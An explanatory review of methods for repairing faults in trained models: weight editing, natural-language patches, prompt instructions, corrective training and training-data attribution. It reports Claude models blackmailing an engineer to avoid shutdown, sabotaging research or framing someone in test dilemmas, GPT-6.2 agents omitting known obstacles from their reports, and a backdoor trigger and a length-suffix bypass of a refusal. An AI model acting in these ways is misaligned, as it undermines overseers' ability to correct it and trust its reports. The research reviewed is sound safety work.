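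A developer can calculate all these shares before making the edit but, as with removing a direction, can't calculate their effect on later non-linear layers. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) makes a related argument about whole language models. It attributes the unwanted effects of edits mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which may not match how people would group the same facts.

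### Treating a snowy road as a road

The best evidence that such an edit can change a rule, and not just one answer, comes from image classifiers. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and made a copy in which a snow texture covered the road. The key came from the layer's input for the snowy copy, and the value from its output for the original. After the edit, the layer should treat snow on a road as it treats a road. The method does not use the label "police van". Because the layer also contained a non-linear step, the researchers found $\Lambda$ by numerical search instead of using the formula.

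They tested the edit on photographs of seven other kinds of object in snow, such as fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights. The edited classifier made fewer errors on several of them, while fine-tuning on the same single example did not help. To look for side effects, they checked the 246 pictures in the ordinary test set that contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures. The snow test was small, with about 20 photographs of most objects and nine of traffic lights.

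A second edit dealt with a spurious feature. The classifier CLIP mistook household objects for iPods when they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" attached. Santurkar and colleagues edited the model to process the written word like a blank patch, again using one example, and this corrected every such error in their photographs of six kinds of object. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but the model then tended to associate the word with the object in the example, or became worse at recognising real iPods.

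For a larger test, the researchers used one program to find things such as roads and wheels in pictures and another to change their appearance, for instance by making wheels look wooden. They edited each classifier with a few examples from one class and counted how many of the errors caused by the changed appearance disappeared. Both editing and fine-tuning worked on the class that supplied the examples. On other classes, editing with three examples often removed more than 20 percentage points of the errors, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. This supports the idea that the edit reaches similar cases through shared keys. The researchers rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 points, so the comparison covers only edits that left accuracy nearly intact.

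They also warn that the snow edit would be wrong for a classifier that needs snow to recognise something else.

### Rewriting a fact in a language model

Most later research has used the same mathematics to change facts in language models, for example to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Changing a fact is a narrower task than changing a rule, but it allows thousands of tests.

ROME edits a matrix in one of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues choose the key by running the model on about 50 short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the matrix's inputs at the last token of the name. They choose the value by searching for a matrix output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the subject as the same kind of thing. They estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text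 and then apply the formula.

ROME was tested on 7,500 false statements, because the model might already have given a true statement a high probability. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL, an early language model, gave the new answer a higher probability than the right one on the original prompt and on reworded prompts. It also shows how often the right answer was still more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

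| Method | New answer, original prompt | New answer, reworded prompts | Right answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Changes made by fine-tuning either spread to other subjects or failed to carry over to new wordings, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared the generated texts and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store knowledge, not for maintaining them in practice. They also note that its edits work in one direction. A model edited with a new fact about the Space Needle still needs a separate edit for the reverse statement about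 Seattle's landmark.

### Letting the edited model answer freely

These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers. Many other tests use teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the right answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, show how much this overstates an edit's success. In one of their examples, the question is whom Grete Stern married, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. Even if the edited model would have begun with a different first name, the test supplies "Horacio" and gives the model credit for predicting "Coppola". The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides anything wrong the model would have added.

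Yang, Sun and colleagues edited three language models on questions the models had answered wrongly, making each edit to a fresh copy. They then let the edited models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the results for the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights.

| Method | Usual test | Free answer | Free answer, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
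| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME, corrected version | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND (a second network computes the edit) | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| WISE (adds a separate memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| GRACE (adds a separate memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Edited models averaged 38.5% when they answered freely, against about 96% in the usual tests. WISE and GRACE did worst, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added wrong information. Fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME here, though ROME was ahead on the newer Llama 3, by 69.1% to 56.0%. ROME's advantage over fine-tuning therefore depends on the model and the test. Single edits did little harm to answers to unrelated questions.

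Later studies examine whether an edited model that gives the right answer has learned the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) negated the edited statement, the test question or both. Scores barely changed, as if a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris also answered "Paris" when asked where it is not. The edits seem to have linked the subject to a word regardless of the sentence's meaning. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) similarly objects that the usual tests examine only the model's text, so they can't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

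When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning can expose a conflict between an edit and what the model had already learned. *CRANE* (2026) describes one deliberately implausible example, in which such a model was edited to identify a picture of the Central Library of Mexico's national university as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model passed the teacher-forcing test almost perfectly, but when it reasoned freely, it recognised the library and explicitly rejected the edit.

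In a related stress test, *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) forced a model to begin its reply with the new fact and then let it continue. The model then contradicted that fact and returned to the old one. The paper treats this as the ideal result of an edit that changes only the answer. But the test did not change the model's weights, and the paper does not claim to refute every editing method.

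Researchers have begun to change their tests accordingly. For instance, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the model's freely generated answers as a core measure. This is the measure that matters for a repair, because nobody supplies the right answer to a model in use.

### Consequences that do not follow

A corrected fact usually has consequences. If a model learns that a footballer has moved to a club in another country, it should also change its answer about where the player lives. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of such consequences from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. For one edit, which gives the musician Prince an additional sibling named Nicholas Carminowe, the questions include:

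- whether Carminowe also has Prince as a sibling
- who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are (the founder is Prince)
- who the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is, which is Prince's full name
- who Prince's mother is, which should not change

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model knew beforehand. Average accuracy for the three editing methods still ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy was at least 86.8% on questions that used another name for the subject. For ROME on GPT-2, it was only 26.5% on questions about logical consequences, such as the reversed sibling relation, and about 38% on questions that combined the edit with another fact.

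Unrelated facts about the same subject, such as Prince's mother, did no better, at 37.6%. Meng and colleagues had checked similar subjects and found little damage. The formula for the other keys suggests why the results differ. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so every fact about Prince has nearly the same key and receives nearly the whole change. A question about Carminowe has a different key and receives little of the change, even though the edit implies a new answer. The overlap between keys depends on how the model represents names rather than on what the edit logically implies.

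When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, LLaMA's average accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME. Larger models were also more accurate about the consequences of a ROME edit, at least among the older models in the study. These questions don't test whether a model that states a corrected fact will also act on it in later decisions.

### Many edits in a row

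A model may need many repairs over time, and the formula shows how they can interfere with each other. If $C$ is the identity, a second edit at the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ also changes the value at $(1,\,0)$, where the first edit was made, by 60% as much as it changes the value at its own key. This partly undoes or distorts the first edit. ROME computes the covariance $C$ once from general text, so $C$ does not specifically protect earlier edits.

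*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that even a few edits can make a language model collapse. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced some of these failures, those caused by a single edit, to irregularities in ROME's code. Models edited with their corrected version did not collapse, even after many successive edits.

A model can lose its edits even while it still works. Yang, Sun and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, but average success across the methods they tested still fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that both the edits and the model's general abilities held steady at first, then deteriorated rapidly after the tenth round of editing and collapsed almost entirely. The decline went along with gradual damage to the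 directions in which the weight matrix acts most strongly, where the paper finds general abilities concentrated. A developer who tests only the model's answers could therefore miss this damage and wrongly conclude after ten rounds that the next one is safe.

Newer methods try to limit this damage. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, instead of adding a correction to them. In tests with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, this method largely preserved general abilities over 4,000 successive edits, while earlier methods deteriorated significantly. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether an edit also carries over to its logical consequences.

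### Choosing the layer

The developer also has to decide which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues did this with an explanation method called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one place at a time. The more probability the right answer regains, the more that place contributes. On average, the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the name, so the researchers edited there.

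*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit works because it changes the place where the model stores the fact. The study examined 652 facts, one at a time, that were known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editors usually change. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and measured how much the new answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

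The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of -0.13). ROME achieved an average of over 96% of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little explanatory power for reworded prompts, similar subjects, another dataset and other editing methods. It again added almost nothing when Hase and colleagues tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

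They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Causal tracing would then correctly show where information passes through an unedited model, but not where best to change it. A developer repairing a model therefore can't justify the choice of layer by an accurate explanation alone. The developer has to try the edit at several layers, or use an explanation that estimates the effect of the edit itself.

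Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, take the latter route for image classifiers. They start with a picture that contains a spurious feature and a cleaned copy without it. The picture with the feature supplies the key, and the cleaned copy supplies the value. For each activation $i$ in layer $l$, they calculate how much it contributes to the difference between the two outputs:

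$$M_i^l=(h_i^l-\tilde h_i^l)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i^l}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\tilde h_i^l$ and $h_i^l$ are the activations for the original and the cleaned picture. The integral averages the gradient of the output $f$ while the picture changes gradually from one to the other. In every layer these contributions add up to the same total, so the total can't single out a layer. The method therefore combines them with the direction in which the edit would change the weights, and scores each layer by

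$$G_l=\big\lVert M^l\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top\big\rVert$$

It edits the layer with the highest score, then recalculates the scores and repeats. It stops when the two outputs are close enough or the loss of accuracy reaches a set limit.

In one test, the researchers added a logo to half the training pictures of one class, so that the logo helped predict that class. Another test used the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches, where the affected class is harmless lesions. The table gives accuracy on the affected class with and without the spurious feature. An ideal repair makes the two figures equal without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. The compensation rows show results for the two versions of Class Artifact Compensation.

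| Repair | Logo absent | Logo present | Patch absent | Patch present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 100.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned pictures | 89.0% | 99.6% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Projective compensation, 20 cleaned pictures | 16.9% | 17.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Augmentative compensation, 20 cleaned pictures | 76.8% | 79.3% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Editing the last layer | 96.7% | 98.9% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
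| Editing the layers chosen by attribution | 94.3% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The edits used one cleaned picture for the logo and ten for the skin lesions. They nearly closed the gap, with little loss of performance on clean pictures. The projective version also closed it, but only because the network failed on both kinds of picture. On the skin lesions, the repaired network recognised far fewer harmless lesions with patches than before, because it had lost a clue and gained no better one. Its overall accuracy still rose from 79% to 80%.

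A third test used pictures of birds whose background usually indicates the correct answer. The repair raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 62.9% to 69.2% and left overall accuracy at 87.7%. The model still misclassified nearly a third of that group's pictures.

An experiment with hidden triggers, which make a network give an answer chosen by an attacker, shows how well the edit works on similar cases. The researchers repaired a network using a single picture with the trigger in the bottom right corner. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.7% to 6.4% in that corner and from 99.6% to 9.2% in the top left corner, which the repair had not used.

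Choosing the layer by attribution accounts for only part of this success, since editing the last layer also worked well. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues tested the choice by editing every candidate layer of 12 networks separately, and found that the attribution score had picked the best layer in nine. The score estimates what an edit would achieve, whereas causal tracing measures what the unedited activations contribute, so this result does not contradict Hase and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the score works for language models.

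Someone also has to make the cleaned copy. For the skin lesions, the researchers covered each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph. A doctor could delete asthma from a patient's record, but an edit based on that copy would only make the network ignore asthma. To make asthma raise the predicted risk, the developer would have to take the new value from somewhere else, such as a condition the network already links to high risk.

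## Can a correction be given in plain language?

A doctor who objects to the asthma rule can say that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so it should raise the predicted risk. The methods described so far translate that statement into another form, such as marks on an input or a new value for a layer, and can lose part of its meaning. For instance, a penalty on wrong reasons can stop asthma from affecting the prediction but can't make it raise the predicted risk. If the model accepts text, the developer can try giving it the statement itself.

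### A sentence as a patch

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, built text classifiers that accept corrections written as if-then sentences. One of their classifiers decides whether a review is positive or negative. If it misreads slang, the developer can write "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

Two added parts of the network process this patch. The gate estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the condition is true of the review $x$. The interpreter reads the review together with the consequence and makes a new prediction, $I(x,q)$. The output is a mixture of the new prediction and the old one, $f(x)$:

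$$f'(x)=g(x,c)\,I(x,q)+\big(1-g(x,c)\big)\,f(x)$$

The two sentences in the table are examples from Murty and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. The last three columns give the probability that the review is positive.

| Review (invented figures) | Gate | Old prediction | Interpreter | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tacos were the bomb" | 0.90 | 30% | 95% | 88.5% |
| The same, gate too low | 0.20 | 30% | 95% | 43.0% |
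| "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" | 0.02 | 10% | 80% | 11.4% |
| The same, gate too high | 0.70 | 10% | 80% | 59.0% |

In the first row the gate detects that "bomb" describes a food, tacos, so the new prediction dominates and the review becomes positive. In the third row the condition is false and the output hardly changes. In the other two rows the gate is wrong, so the patch either fails to correct the fault or classifies a bomb alert as a favourable review.

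The patch changes the model's final output by $g(I-f)$, so the change can never be larger than $g$. With a gate of 0.02, the probability moves by at most 2 percentage points. Before switching the patch on, a developer can therefore run the gate alone over old reviews and list every one that the patch could noticeably affect. A rank-one edit allows a similar calculation only for the edited layer, not for the final output.

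Some patches don't need the interpreter because the consequence is the answer itself, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". When there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest gate value.

### Training a model to use patches

Murty and colleagues started from T5-large, an older language model that did not reliably follow such sentences. They first trained it on ordinary labelled texts, then on made-up texts and patches that they generated from a few templates. A typical pair was the review "The food at the restaurant was wug" and the patch "If food is described as wug, then food is bad". After this stage, a developer can add patches without any further training. (Yao and colleagues, by contrast, had to retrain their models on the rules derived from people's explanations.)

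The nonsense words keep the model from learning to ignore the patches. If the made-up reviews used "yummy" and "greasy", the model could learn from the labels which word is positive and wouldn't need the patch. So "wug" means something good in one example and something bad in another, and only the patch reveals which. The consequence alone doesn't predict the label either. Otherwise the model could answer "positive" whenever a patch contained "food is good", whatever the review was about. Without the nonsense words, accuracy on tests where the patch supplied the decisive information fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

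For each text, training raised the gate's value $g$ for a condition that was true of the text and lowered it for randomly chosen conditions that were false.

The first tests used short artificial reviews. A patch might make "weird" negative when it describes food. The classifier then had to apply this to a weird pizza, but not to a weird waiter or to tacos that were not weird. It did so without error. When Murty and colleagues instead put the patch in front of the review and ran the original model on the combined text, the model gave the intended answer 68.7% of the time, but it also changed its answer for 36.2% of the reviews that the patch should not have affected.

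They then used real texts. For the review tests, they wrote a few patches after looking at 10 to 20 errors. They did the same for a classifier that decides whether a text describes two people as married. The table gives accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the F1 score.

| Test | Original model | Patch training, no patches used | Text-matching rules | Patches placed in the prompt | Patches |
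|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing "star" | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang | 89.1 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Slang words in their ordinary sense | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Marriages | 65.5 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

The gains on reviews are small, partly because the model was already right about 90% of the time. The slang rows are more informative. Both the patches and a rule that replaces "bomb" with "good" corrected many slang reviews, but only the rule caused errors on sentences about real bombs.

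Murty and colleagues also tested how well patches control the classifier when a review praises the food and criticises the service, or the reverse. Each patch specified which of the two should decide the label. The patched classifier's answers agreed with the applicable patch 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the original model. When the patch did not apply, 99.4% of answers stayed the same.

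Fine-tuning took more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches for the star reviews and for the marriages. For slang it took only 16, but the fine-tuned models became much worse at recognising the same words in their ordinary sense. This comparison leaves out the work of finding the errors to patch. In a model that is right 93.6% of the time, someone has to check about 150 labelled reviews to find ten errors. Patches therefore have the largest advantage for a developer who already has a list of failure cases, for example from users' complaints.

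### Where the gate goes wrong

A patch is easy to explain, since anyone can read it. But the sentence describes what the developer intended, and the gate can behave quite differently. One of the seven patches in the marriage test was "If $p_1$ is the widow of $p_2$, then label is positive". Murty and colleagues looked at the texts where this patch had changed the answer and found that the condition was true in only 10.9% of them. Over all seven patches, the figure was 42.9%. Even among the changes that corrected a wrong answer, the condition was false more than a quarter of the time. The F1 score rose by 7.4 points, but part of that gain came from applying patches to texts where their conditions were false.

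The patches also depended on each other. Without any patches, the patch-trained model had an F1 score of 61.4. Four of the seven patches lowered this when used alone, one of them to 49.4, yet all seven together raised it to 72.9. The gate values were often too high but tended to be in the right order, so in the full set a more suitable patch usually took precedence. This complicates the claim that patches are easy to remove. If a developer deletes one patch, its cases go to the patch with the next-highest gate value, which may do more harm than the deleted one. Deleting all of them restores the patch-trained model, which scored 4.1 points lower than the original model on this test.

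Murty and colleagues point out further limits. The system can't combine two patches, so it could not use "caviar is a kind of food" together with a patch about how people describe food. Each additional patch slows every prediction. The developer also has to foresee the kinds of patches people will write, because the researchers expect poor results on kinds that the templates did not cover, such as patches that require counting.

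### Instructions to current models

Current language models follow written instructions far better than T5 did, so a developer can often write the correction into the text the model reads before each task. OpenAI did this for two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, that both models performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent might, for example, finish a task without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

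A repair like this is quick to make, readable and easy to withdraw. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so the tendency to omit obstacles remains in the model and can appear wherever the instruction is missing. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 would presumably have to add a similar instruction. An instruction also has no separate gate. The same computation determines whether it applies and what follows from it, and the developer has no number that bounds its effect on other tasks.

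Instructions also accumulate. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their standing instructions and task prompts so that the model does not have to read too much. An instruction that corrected a fault in one model may be unnecessary in the next, so someone has to test whether it still has an effect.

How well an instruction works seems to depend on the fault. When Cohen and colleagues put a new fact in the prompt, LLaMA handled the fact's consequences much better than after an edit to its weights. But when Sakib and colleagues told a model to base its diagnoses on clinical findings alone, the instruction introduced more errors than it fixed. An agent can compare its report with what happened during the task and add a file it left out. A model told to ignore a patient's gender can't make a similar check, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show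 whether gender influenced it. This pattern is a guess, since it rests on only a few cases with models of very different ability.

### From instructions to training

A developer can also use an instruction to produce training data. The model answers with the instruction in place, the developer deletes the instruction from the records, and further training teaches the model to answer that way without it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this technique among others to repair a serious fault in Anthropic's Claude models. (Prompts can also serve during training to keep a model from learning a trait, which is a separate method.)

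The fault appeared in fictional dilemmas in which the model works on its own as an agent. In one, it learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In two others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such acts, other training might have produced them as a by-product, or the training in good behaviour might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the relevant training had consisted of conversations, not tasks in which the model uses tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to rely on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often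 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first tried the obvious repair, which was to train the model on dilemmas like those in the test. They generated thousands of these dilemmas and kept only the answers in which the model refused. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new answers with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The model refused in both sets of answers, but in the second it more often discussed its values and explained its refusal.

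In a third dataset, a person rather than the model faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The model gives a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. The model uses no tools and is not under threat. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over the three test dilemmas.

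| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Cases like the test, model refuses | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, model refuses and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting step | not given | 19% |

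Almost all the benefit of the advice data depended on the final rewriting step, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and revised it. Revising the prompts mattered much less, since skipping it raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. The "reasons" in these experiments are the explanations in the model's visible answers, because the researchers had switched off its separate thinking.

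On the test dilemmas alone, training on the large set of test-like cases would look as good as training on the advice. In an automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on the test risky. It removes the symptom that would have revealed the fault and leaves much of the fault in place. Anthropic had used such cases in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

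### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contains no example conversations. It consisted of documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories narrated the character's reasons as well as its actions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, but none was specifically about blackmail. A large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a different starting model and a single dilemma, so they are not comparable with the table. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

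The improvement lasted through later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives scores for them. Kutasov and colleagues also varied that later training. They added descriptions of tools useless for the task to conversations with harmful requests, and made the accompanying instructions more varied and complex. Together, these changes made behaviour in the test dilemmas improve somewhat faster. This fits their explanation that the original training had left a gap, but it does not show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

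A model can learn what the constitution contains without acting on it. Models that recalled the document better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they absorbed more than the wording. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

These results show that a correction expressed as reasons can carry over to situations that look nothing like the training data, but not that it usually will. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found their best dataset by trying many variants, several of which failed. Two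 sets of answers with the same refusals led to misbehaviour rates of 15% and 3%, a difference that nobody could have predicted from the behaviour they demonstrated.

The evidence also comes from only one company's models, mostly small and medium-sized, and the dilemmas and the audit cover a limited set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit errors in its reward if other training encouraged that. They do not fully understand why documents taught the constitution better than conversations with the same content, and they acknowledge that such gaps limit how well they can predict the effects of these methods in new settings.

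## Can the fault be traced to training data and repaired there?

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's blackmail came mainly from a gap in its training, and they filled the gap with new data. Other faults, such as the asthma rule, come from examples already in the training data. If a developer can find the responsible examples, the obvious repair is to remove or correct them and retrain the model.

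Training-data attribution estimates how a model would differ if a given example had been left out of its training data. You could measure this directly by removing the example and retraining, but repeating that for each of several hundred thousand examples would take too much computation.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, so the average gradient is zero there. Removing an example $z$ takes its share of the gradient, $\frac1n\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, out of the balance, and the weights have to shift to restore it. The shift is approximately

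$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in each direction. For any output $f$, such as a patient's predicted risk, the change is then

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

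This is the influence function. It needs no retraining, and the developer can reuse most of the calculation for every example in the data.

In an invented example, a model has a single weight $\theta$, the predicted risk of death for asthmatics. It learns from ten asthmatics, one of whom died ($y=1$), with the loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$. Training sets $\theta$ to 0.10, $H$ is 1, and the gradient for a survivor is $0.10-0=0.10$. Removing one survivor should therefore raise the predicted risk by $0.10/10$, or one percentage point.

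| Records removed (invented figures) | Risk, estimated | Risk, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One survivor | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| The patient who died | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Five survivors | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| All nine survivors | 19.0% | 100.0% |

The estimate is good for one record but poor for large groups, because it assumes the model hardly changes. Most repairs involve groups, but Koh and Liang left the effect of groups as an open question. The last row also shows why deleting data is a bad repair for the asthma fault. The survivors' records are accurate, and the model has nothing better to learn from without them.

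Koh and Liang tried the method on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Its weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 attributes had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when they computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one of these children, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. In another test, they flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset. They found the wrong labels faster by starting with the most influential messages than by starting with those with the highest loss.

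The formula's assumptions fail for large networks, because training stops before it reaches a minimum and many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the calculation up to models with 52 billion weights by approximating $H$. They acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. The functions instead estimate the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its present weights and outputs. They also found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many training texts, which makes it harder to repair a fault by deleting a few of them.

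### Erasing harmful examples

Tanno and colleagues work backwards from the failure cases. They train the faulty model a little further on the failures $\mathcal F$, with a penalty on changing weights that matter for the original data. Then they check how this affects the model's opinion of each training example:

$$r(z)=\log p(z\mid\hat\theta)-\log p(z\mid\hat\theta_{+\mathcal F})$$

Here $p(z\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the example's label. Suppose a picture of a 7 is labeled "1", and learning from the failures lowers the probability of that label from 0.8 to 0.4. Its score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. A positive score means the example conflicts with the corrections, so it is suspect. One extra round of training is enough to score all the examples. If that round is a single step, the score reduces to an influence function.

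To erase the suspects $\mathcal C$, Tanno and colleagues search for weights that maximise

$$-\log p(\mathcal C\mid\theta)-\frac N2(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top F(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The first term makes the labels of the suspect training examples less probable. The second term limits changes to the other weights, especially those that are important for the $N$ training examples, as measured by the matrix $F$.

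They tested this on small image classifiers after swapping some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. Their score found the wrong labels sooner than earlier influence methods did. Removing the flagged pictures and fine-tuning on the rest also corrected held-out failures without harming other predictions. On the digits, removing about 1,000 flagged pictures worked better than removing every mislabelled one, so some correctly labelled pictures had done harm too. When the researchers instead added random noise to pictures, the score flagged few of them, and removing all the noisy pictures corrected few failures. A developer who deletes whatever looks defective may therefore remove the wrong examples.

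On the digits, erasing came much closer to the results of fine-tuning than an earlier deletion method did. On photographs, it corrected more failures than that method but preserved slightly fewer correct predictions. All this assumes the failures come from harmful data and not, for instance, from the network's design.

### Training pairs that taught a model to comply

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a more realistic fault, one that nobody had planted. It arose in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, during preference training with DPO. The trained model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the user added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, it complied in 95% of attempts. The version saved just before preference training refused both requests every time.

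To find the responsible training data, the researchers describe the fault and each training pair in the same terms:

1. They take a prompt to which the two versions respond differently and run both responses through the earlier version. They average the activations over each response and subtract the earlier version's average from the later version's. The mean of these differences over 150 prompts is the behaviour vector $b$.
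2. For each training pair, they make the same calculation with the accepted response minus the rejected one. This gives a vector $d$, which represents what the pair teaches.
3. They rank the pairs by cosine similarity, $\cos(b,d)=\dfrac{b\cdot d}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the first number measures compliance versus refusal and the second measures length. The behaviour vector is $(3,1)$ because the faulty responses comply and are a little longer.

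| Training pair (invented figures) | $d$ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response complies with a harmful request, rejected one refuses | $(2,0)$ | 0.95 |
| The same pair with the labels swapped | $(-2,0)$ | -0.95 |
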